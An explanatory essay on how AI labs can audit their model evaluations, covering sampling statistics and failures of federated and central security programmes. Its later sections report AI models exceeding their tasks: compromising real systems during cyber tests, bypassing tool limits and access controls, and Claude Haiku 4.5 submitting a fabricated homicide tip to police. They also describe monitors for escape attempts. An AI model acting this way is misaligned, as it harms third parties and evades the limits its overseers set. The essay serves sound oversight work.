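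Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each unit and ρ is the correlation between items in the same unit. With five items from each of five units and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 25 items give about as much information as 11 independent ones.

That weakens the conclusion considerably. At 95% confidence, the highest defect rate consistent with a clean sample is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 11% for 25 independent items but 23% for 25 ÷ 2.2 = 11.4 items. If all items within a unit were alike, the 25 would count as only five, and the auditor could rule out only rates above 45%. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and a lab would have to estimate its own from past audits.

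An example shows where the loss comes from. A lab has ten teams with four evaluations each, and four of the 40 evaluations are defective. The auditor has time to check ten evaluations, and a check always finds a defect if there is one. The table gives the chance of finding at least one defective evaluation.

| How the auditor picks ten evaluations | One team has all four defects | Four teams have one defect each |
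|---|---|---|
| Two from each of five random teams | 50% | 71% |
| At random from all 40 | 70% | 70% |
| One from each of the ten teams | 100% | 68% |

If defects are concentrated in one team and the auditor visits only half the teams, there is an even chance of missing that team, and checking more evaluations at the teams visited does not improve those odds. Sampling an evaluation from every team has almost no disadvantage when defects are scattered and helps a great deal when they are concentrated. A lab with ten teams should therefore sample all ten in every audit, even if that means checking only one or two evaluations from each.

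The lab also has to decide whether its teams are similar enough for a single conclusion to cover them all. For organisations with several sites, GAO/CIGIE tells auditors to consider how uniform the controls are, whether a site can change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether anyone needs a separate conclusion about each site. Sites that differ too much each need their own sample. By these criteria, a central lab is clearly one population. A federated lab is closer to one if its teams use locked settings, and closer to ten if each team adjusts its own harness. With ten populations of four evaluations, an auditor can reach a firm conclusion about a team only by checking all four. Letting teams test in their own way therefore makes auditing them more work, which a lab should consider when deciding how much freedom to give them.

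### Random, risk-based and surprise selection

The sample-size formula works only if the auditor picks at random. The PCAOB requires that every item have a chance of selection, ideally from the whole period under audit. In a lab, that includes evaluations that teams rush to finish just before a launch. The simplest way is to number all completed evaluations and select from them with a random number generator.

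The auditor then has to check whatever the computer picks. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, auditors can drop a candidate after a preliminary look if the risk seems low, but they can't drop one they chose at random. Lost records also need a firm rule, because otherwise a team could improve its audit results by losing its worst logs. The PCAOB and GAO/CIGIE both generally treat an item as a failure if the auditor can't find the evidence and has no other way to check it.

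With risk-based selection, the auditor picks the evaluations that seem most likely to have defects. Warning signs might include a score just under a threshold, an evaluation that took half the usual time, a team with many waivers, or an evaluator and developers who describe the same test differently, as happened in the study by Fucci and colleagues. This usually finds more defective evaluations than random selection does. If 10% of all evaluations have defects but 40% of the suspicious ones do, ten checks of suspicious evaluations will find four defective ones on average, compared with one from ten random checks. Bodkin and colleagues think that such signs matter most when failures are rare, because random checks would then take too long to find one.

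When a lab chooses evaluations to audit because they look suspicious, the results apply only to the evaluations checked. GAO/CIGIE says it is incorrect to project them to the rest. A lab that finds defects in four of ten suspicious evaluations can't report an overall defect rate of 40%, nor can it say its other evaluations are fine if it finds no defects in those ten.

An auditor can combine surprise with either method of selection, because it only concerns how much notice the team gets. In the proposal for comprehension audits, the auditors prepare without telling the people responsible, then schedule the meeting too soon for anyone to learn what they should already have known. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the audit is recorded as "Unable to Assess". In an evaluation audit, short notice would mainly stop a team from rerunning a test or writing up its notes afterwards. A central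 group that automatically receives every log as the test runs already has most of that protection. Surprise still helps the auditor check what the logs don't record, such as whether the evaluator can explain why an odd result was acceptable. It makes what the auditor sees more typical, but doesn't make the sample larger or more representative.

For 40 team evaluations, a sensible plan might be to check 20 at random, two from each of ten teams, and another five that look suspicious, all without notice. The lab should count the two groups separately so that anyone who later needs the defect rate, such as the independent auditor that Illinois will require from 2028, can calculate it from the random checks alone. Each evaluation would have at least an even chance of being checked, which may improve the work before any audit takes place. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people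 who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automated systems. They expect their own audits to have a similar effect, but nobody has measured it yet.

### Acting on one defect

One defect in 59 checks does not prove that the teams are failing. If the true defect rate is 2%, below the 5% threshold, a sample of 59 will be clean only about 30% of the time, so a lab with good teams should expect to find at least one defect in most audits. But the lab can no longer claim to have ruled out a rate of 5%, because the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 7.8%.

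A lab that expects an occasional defect can draw a larger sample from the start. At 95% confidence, 93 checks with at most one defect also rule out a 5% defect rate. For 90% confidence, GAO/CIGIE similarly allows no defects in 45 items, one in 78 and two in 105.

The lab shouldn't draw 59, find a defect, and then check 34 more as if it had planned on 93 all along. If the true defect rate is 5%, this second chance raises the probability of wrongly passing from about 5% to 7.5%, and further chances raise it more. GAO/CIGIE says that expanding a sample is generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it, and tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist first.

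The team should first run the missing test, and the lab should limit the model's use until the result is in. The auditor then needs to find the cause, which determines where else to look. The PCAOB distinguishes misunderstanding and carelessness from deliberate irregularities, which call for a wider investigation. For example, the defect might be a token budget set at half the required level. If it came from a shared settings file, every team has the problem, and a script can search all the logs. If one evaluator misread the rule, the auditor should check that person's other evaluations and probably rewrite the rule. If somebody lowered the budget to get a better-looking result, the auditor should check everything the team has submitted and ask who else knew. These follow-up checks are meant to find affected models, so their results don't belong in the estimate of the defect rate.

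Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, a failed audit pauses the work in question and any release that depends on it, and repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release. The individuals involved face no discipline and no mark on their performance reviews, so that they will answer honestly. This protection seems right for mistakes in evaluations too, but not for hiding a bad result.

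A lab should also expect its early audits to find more failures than planned. GAO/CIGIE warns that this can happen in the first two years of a new audit, when the auditor knows less about how well the controls work. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds. For a model team, these could be the harness version, the settings and the name of the evaluator, so a clean result should lapse if the evaluator leaves.

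### Sampling or checking every high-risk model

Sampling works well for failures that are widespread. Comprehension audits are mainly meant to detect a systematic loss of understanding, and if a quarter of the work has the problem, 17 random audits will almost certainly find a case. But a missed biological weapons capability may come from a single bad evaluation among 60. A sample of 23, which was enough to find one of six defects, has only a 38% chance (23 ÷ 60) of including that evaluation. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check 57, so the lab may as well check all 60.

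Auditing standards allow for this. PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which the risk of sampling isn't justified and to sample the rest. In GAO/CIGIE's example, the auditor checks every inventory item worth more than $10 million, samples the others, and combines the results into a conclusion about the whole inventory. In the 60-release example, that would mean checking all 20 high-risk evaluations and a random sample of 21 of the other 40. If four of those 40 had defects, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. Reading all 41 records would take about 21 staff-days, at half a staff-day each.

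Checking a clean result is more useful for a high-risk release than for a lower-risk one if the lab can rank its models well by risk. With the example's good ranking, each high-risk release is eight times as likely to be dangerous as a lower-risk one. The central group, which tests the high-risk releases, misses 10% of dangers, and the supported teams, which test the others, miss 25%. A clean result for a high-risk release is therefore about three times as likely to be wrong (8 × 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2), even though the better testers produced it. If the ranking is no better than chance, the teams' clean results are 2.5 times as likely to be wrong as the central group's. A lab should therefore check every high-risk evaluation for dangerous capabilities, because it has some idea which models are risky. The ranking is much less reliable for alignment, so the lab should put more of its effort there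 into random checks across all the models.

The PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error, by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise the error. If a check finds 70% of defects and one of a lab's 20 high-risk evaluations is defective, the lab will miss it 30% of the time even if it checks all 20. It would do better to improve those checks than to add checks of low-risk evaluations. For a missed weapons capability, improving the check means retesting the model with a stronger harness rather than rereading the records.

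The reviewer must also be someone who didn't run the original evaluation. This is hard to arrange in a mixed lab, where the central group runs all the high-risk evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues exclude any auditor who had a meaningful role in the work. Members of a large central group could check each other's evaluations, but they would still share a harness and a manager, so an outside evaluator is preferable for the few models that matter most. If the group does the retesting itself and takes two staff-days for each high-risk model, that adds 40 staff-days to the 21 for reading records. That would leave 139 of its 200 spare staff-days to support the teams, or about three and a half for each lower-risk release instead of five.

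## How federated and central programmes fail

An audit can find a defective evaluation, but the lab also has to work out why its programme let the defect through. Official inquiries into security failures help with this, because the investigators could interview staff and read internal records. Most of these inquiries began after a disaster, so they are better evidence of how programmes fail than of how often they fail.

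### Rules that nobody confirms

The US health department describes its security programme as federated. Its central technology office writes the policies, and its divisions, such as the Indian Health Service, carry them out. For the 2025 audit, the accounting firm EY tested five divisions and five systems in each. The department's inspector general published the result, which was "not effective" for the sixth year running. Four of the five divisions could not show that they had tracked every serious flaw in the sample and fixed it within 30 days. Two lacked common secure settings for all their systems, and one had no accurate list of its systems.

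Some divisions may have fixed the flaws without keeping records. But the central office probably could not tell which ones any better than the auditors could, because it was still introducing a tool to show repairs across all the divisions.

The auditors made ten recommendations, and the department rejected three. One of the three concerned business impact analyses, which estimate what an organisation would lose if a system failed. One division had not done any, and neither had the department as a whole. The department replied that under its federated model the analyses were the divisions' job. The auditors agreed, but said the centre still had to confirm that the divisions had done them. The department rejected another recommendation, on accounts with special privileges, for a similar reason, saying that it had the right policies and that the problem was "execution variability".

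The auditors have the better argument. If the centre doesn't have to confirm that the divisions follow its rules, a federated programme is in effect decentralised, but with more paperwork. The department accepted another recommendation, to confirm the divisions' settings and repairs, so it can't object to confirmation in principle. It may reasonably worry about doing the divisions' work for them, but checking that an analysis exists takes far less effort than writing one. HHS OIG still lists all ten recommendations as open, with the next update due in April 2027.

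In a lab, the equivalent would be a register that shows every team meeting the minimum bar when some of the entries have no logs to support them. An early sign is a team that responds late to a request for evidence, or sends a description of its process instead of the log.

Even reliable teams will produce this failure if there are enough of them. Suppose ten teams each have a 95% chance of carrying out a new requirement. The chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If somebody outside the teams checks each one and catches nine lapses in ten, each team's chance of an undetected lapse falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one across the lab falls from 40% to about 5%.

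Much of this checking can be automated. The software that serves models could block any version that lacks a current evaluation record or waiver. This would confirm only that a record exists, so someone would still have to audit the quality of the tests. The lab would also need a logged emergency override, because a fault in the check could otherwise take working products offline.

The Environmental Protection Agency did much better under the same metrics, with an overall rating of level 4, but the two audits are not directly comparable. The agency is far smaller than the health department. For the metrics that apply to individual systems, the auditors in EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) chose one sample system, the agency's main network. The health department's auditors tested 25, which gave the department many more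 chances to fail, even with some clustering by division.

The EPA's programme is also only partly central. Its regional and programme offices are supposed to list staff with major security duties and make sure those staff complete their training. Some offices did not check their lists consistently, and two of the 31 system administrators in the auditors' sample kept their access without the required training. One senior official didn't know that an administrator counted as having major security duties. The EPA had the health department's problem on a smaller scale, despite a good overall rating.

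### The email that missed the right developer

Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had a central security team that sent instructions to the rest of the business. In March 2017, the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the security team forwarded the warning to more than 400 people the next day and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the website where customers disputed errors in their credit files. Intruders got in through that website in May, stayed for 76 days and took data on about 148 million people.

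In *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019), the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the developer who knew about the company's use of Struts was not on the mailing list for the instruction. The developer's manager was on the list but didn't pass the instruction on. Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw about a week later, but the scan missed the website.

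An internal audit in 2015 had already found a backlog of more than 8,500 unrepaired flaws, no complete inventory of the company's technology, and what the auditors called an "honor system" for installing fixes. Equifax did no follow-up audit. Its chief executive later blamed the breach partly on one employee's failure to pass on the instruction, but that is a poor explanation, because such lapses are inevitable and Equifax had no dependable way to notice them.

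A lab could easily repeat this. Suppose the central group discovers that an old version of its harness marks some dangerous answers as refusals, and it emails its list of embedded evaluators to ask them to rerun the affected tests. A research team that copied the harness a year ago has since changed evaluators, and the new one isn't on the list, so the team doesn't rerun its tests and its old results stay in the register as clean.

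The central group should therefore build its mailing list from the inventory of models and harness versions in use, not from a list of people who once asked for updates. It should also require each owner to reply, and then check independently that the work was done. In the harness example, it could search all the evaluation logs for the old version number. The scan at Equifax shows that a second check can fail too, especially if it starts from the same incomplete list as the first. The number of instructions still open after their deadline is a good early warning sign, provided the lab also counts the owners it can't find.

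### One company, two ways of handling keys

In 2023, intruders linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, traced the attack to a Microsoft signing key. Such a key creates the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens.

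Companies replace these keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft automated this for business accounts, but its staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. In 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, the company stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no alert for ageing keys. A key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 was still valid two years later, when the intruders used it.

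The old key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens also let it open business mailboxes. Weaker practice in one part of the company therefore exposed another part's customers, and it was a customer, the State Department, that noticed the intrusion.

Model teams pass weaknesses on in a similar way. Suppose a consumer team fine-tunes a model for a chat product and tests it lightly, which is reasonable for a model with no tools. Later, another team sees "evaluated" in the register and uses the same model to run an internal agent that can edit code. Both teams have followed their own practices, but nobody has tested the model for its new use. The minimum bar's trigger, a change of tools or users, would catch this only if the register listed the tools and users that the evaluation covered.

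The outage shows how an exception can become permanent. A team that suspends a test because the harness is broken usually means to resume it soon, but the test can be forgotten when the person keeping track of it moves to another project. Putting an expiry date on the waiver solves this only if expiry triggers some action. The lab could automatically alert the central group and block further releases until the team runs the test or gets the waiver renewed.

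Microsoft's consumer and business systems could have safely used different methods if both had met the same maximum key age and Microsoft had checked that they did. A lab can likewise allow different harnesses as long as it measures whether each one meets the same standard.

### When the centre is late or wrong

Central programmes can also fail because everyone has to wait for the same office. In 2020, the US standards institute NIST added controls for supply chain risk, the risk from outside suppliers, to its security catalogue. Federal agencies had a year to adopt them. The EPA's chief information officer issued the necessary directive in November 2023, almost two years late. The vendor of the agency's central compliance tool had updated it by March 2025, but in July the agency was still converting its systems' security plans one at a time. EPA OIG found that the agency could not track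 these controls or assess whether they worked on any system that lacked an updated plan.

Federated programmes can have the same trouble, because the divisions still depend on the centre for rules. The health department ordered a stop to policy updates in 2025 while it reviewed and consolidated all its technology policies. Meanwhile, it had no policy telling divisions how to draw up one of the required security profiles, and three of the five divisions in the audit had no process for it. In a lab, the likely equivalent is that no team can run a test for a new danger until the central group adds it to the shared harness. The central group should have a deadline too, and teams should be free to use their own temporary test if the group misses it.

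A lengthening queue is the early sign that a central programme is failing, and waits rise steeply as the group gets busier. Suppose a central group evaluates one model at a time and takes two working days on average, while models arrive at random and vary a lot in how long they take. By a standard formula, the average wait is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) times the average length of an evaluation, where ρ is the share of time the group is busy. If it is busy 80% of the time, a model waits 8 working days on average. At 95%, the average wait is 38 working days. Teams with launch dates will look for ways round a queue that long, so a central group needs a fair amount of spare time to stay effective.

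The other danger of a central programme is a shared tool that doesn't work. The EPA uses a filter to stop staff from emailing sensitive data outside the agency. Its auditors sent four test emails containing invented personal data, and the filter blocked only one. The blocked email contained obviously fake numbers, such as a card number of all ones. Some of the same information got through when the auditors put it in an attachment. The other two emails contained foreign account numbers, which the filter, built on US standards, was not set up to recognise. The vendor also said that the filter needed a keyword such as "credit card" in the text.

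Four emails are too few to estimate how much real data escapes, but they show serious gaps. The agency assumed the filter worked and did not check it regularly. The auditors still gave the metric that covered these results a level 4 rating, so a high rating should not be treated as proof that a particular tool works. Equifax had a similar problem with the equipment that should have revealed its breach. According to the House committee, a device for inspecting the website's traffic had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. Staff noticed suspicious traffic almost as soon as they renewed the certificate.

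A lab's shared grader could fail just as quietly. It might catch a dangerous answer in plain English but miss the same answer in a table, a file or another language, and every team that used it would report a clean result. The central group should regularly test the grader with answers it should flag, in all the forms that real models produce. A single easy example isn't enough, as the blocked email shows. Somebody who didn't build the grader should write the examples, and an unusually long run without alarms should prompt an extra check.

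The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic's partner left connected to the internet by mistake were a shared error of this kind. Anthropic reports that they affected four models in seven runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two organisations. Apparently nobody had checked that the tests were offline. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not identify it until August.

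Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is better than another written rule because it doesn't depend on the partner understanding the instructions. A simple test of the connection before each run would take little effort to add.

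A central default can spread a risk even when everyone follows it correctly. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately made live internet access a standard part of its cyber testing. In the incident that led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A compliance audit would not have found this problem, because the testers were following the default.

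### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, most of which began with ordinary tasks rather than simulated attacks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier hacking incidents.

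The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. On July 18, Anthropic had it make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

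Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nine days later. The harm was small because the police website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, had caught the tip, so no detective wasted time on it. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

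One cause was that the instructions listed forbidden actions, which left the model free to do anything their author hadn't thought of, and random websites allow many different actions. It would have been safer to list permitted actions, such as reading pages and filling in forms without submitting them. Anthropic thinks that clearer targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Although the evaluation was badly set up, it also exposed a real weakness in the model. Anthropic points out that people give models vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on careful wording alone.

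The delay is more worrying for anyone organising evaluations. Anthropic had the log all along, but nobody read it for ten weeks, which made it little better than a rule that nobody confirms. The classifier the company introduced that summer might not have helped, since it flags unexpected internet access and Haiku was supposed to be online. A lab could track the share of its evaluation logs that a person or an automatic monitor has checked within, say, two days. It should set a shorter limit for any test in which a model can affect the outside world.

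Coverage can also fail in a simpler way. METR found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its reinforcement learning runs when METR's 2026 review began, though OpenAI has since extended monitoring to them. A lab should therefore keep a list of what its monitors cover alongside its list of models, and investigate anything that appears on only one of them.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents by switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Central control is especially useful here, because a lab that can cut the connection at one point doesn't have to rely on every team to act on an instruction. The drawback is that tests needing the live web must stop or use a simulation of it, which a model may more easily recognise as a test. A lab in this position could restore access to one evaluation at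 a time, starting with those in which the model can only read web content.

### Causes that reorganising would not fix

Anthropic has not said publicly whether a central group or a model team ran the Haiku test, so the false tip should not be used as evidence against either arrangement. A failure is structural if the same people, with the same time and goals, would probably have avoided it by dividing the work differently. The table applies this definition to the main cases. Its entries are judgements, not findings of the official reports.

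| Case | How much the division of work contributed | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | A lot: the centre did not reliably confirm the divisions' work | Staff cuts, reorganisation and a halt to policy updates |
| Equifax | A lot: the security team issued instructions but could not tell who had followed them | A large backlog and no follow-up to the 2015 audit |
| Microsoft | Some: consumer and business accounts had different practices | The company's priorities |
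| EPA email filter | Little: any shared tool needs testing | Trust in the vendor |
| Anthropic's police tip | Unknown | Loose instructions and slow reading of logs |

Staff cuts certainly made the health department's year worse. They began in March 2025 and, according to HHS OIG, left the department less able to show that staff had carried out key security work on some systems. But the cuts cannot explain the five earlier years of "not effective" ratings. The auditors also named the areas of their assessment that the cuts affected, and repairing flaws was not in any of them, so the missing proof of repairs probably had an older cause. A lab should make the same distinction when a team stops producing evaluations. If the team's evaluator has left, it needs a new one, and moving the work to an equally short-handed central group would not fix the shortage. If nobody had the job of confirming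 the work, more staff would not have helped much.

Incentives mattered more at Microsoft. The review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate and that it had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. Moving the keys to one system would have removed one weakness, but managers can postpone security work in any structure. The equivalent in a lab is an executive who grants every waiver. A central group that reports to that executive would be under the same pressure as the model teams. The security champions who complained of too little support from management might have had the same complaint in a central office.

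Haste affected Anthropic's investigation as well as its testing. The company wanted to disclose the hacking incidents quickly, so its first search, in July, relied on AI agents and missed the fourth incident. It also said at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that their behaviour was misaligned. Publishing early was still the right decision, since the affected companies needed to know. But a lab should label such findings as provisional and set a date for the full investigation, or it may never revisit a convenient first explanation.

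How widely a problem is spread across teams can suggest its cause. Four of the health department's five divisions lacked proof of repairs, which suggests a shared cause, such as weak central checks. The two untrained administrators out of 31 at the EPA look more like local lapses. A lab can interpret its skipped tests and waivers in the same way, but only if it examines every team equally closely. Otherwise, a problem that seems confined to one team may also exist in the others, where nobody has looked for it.
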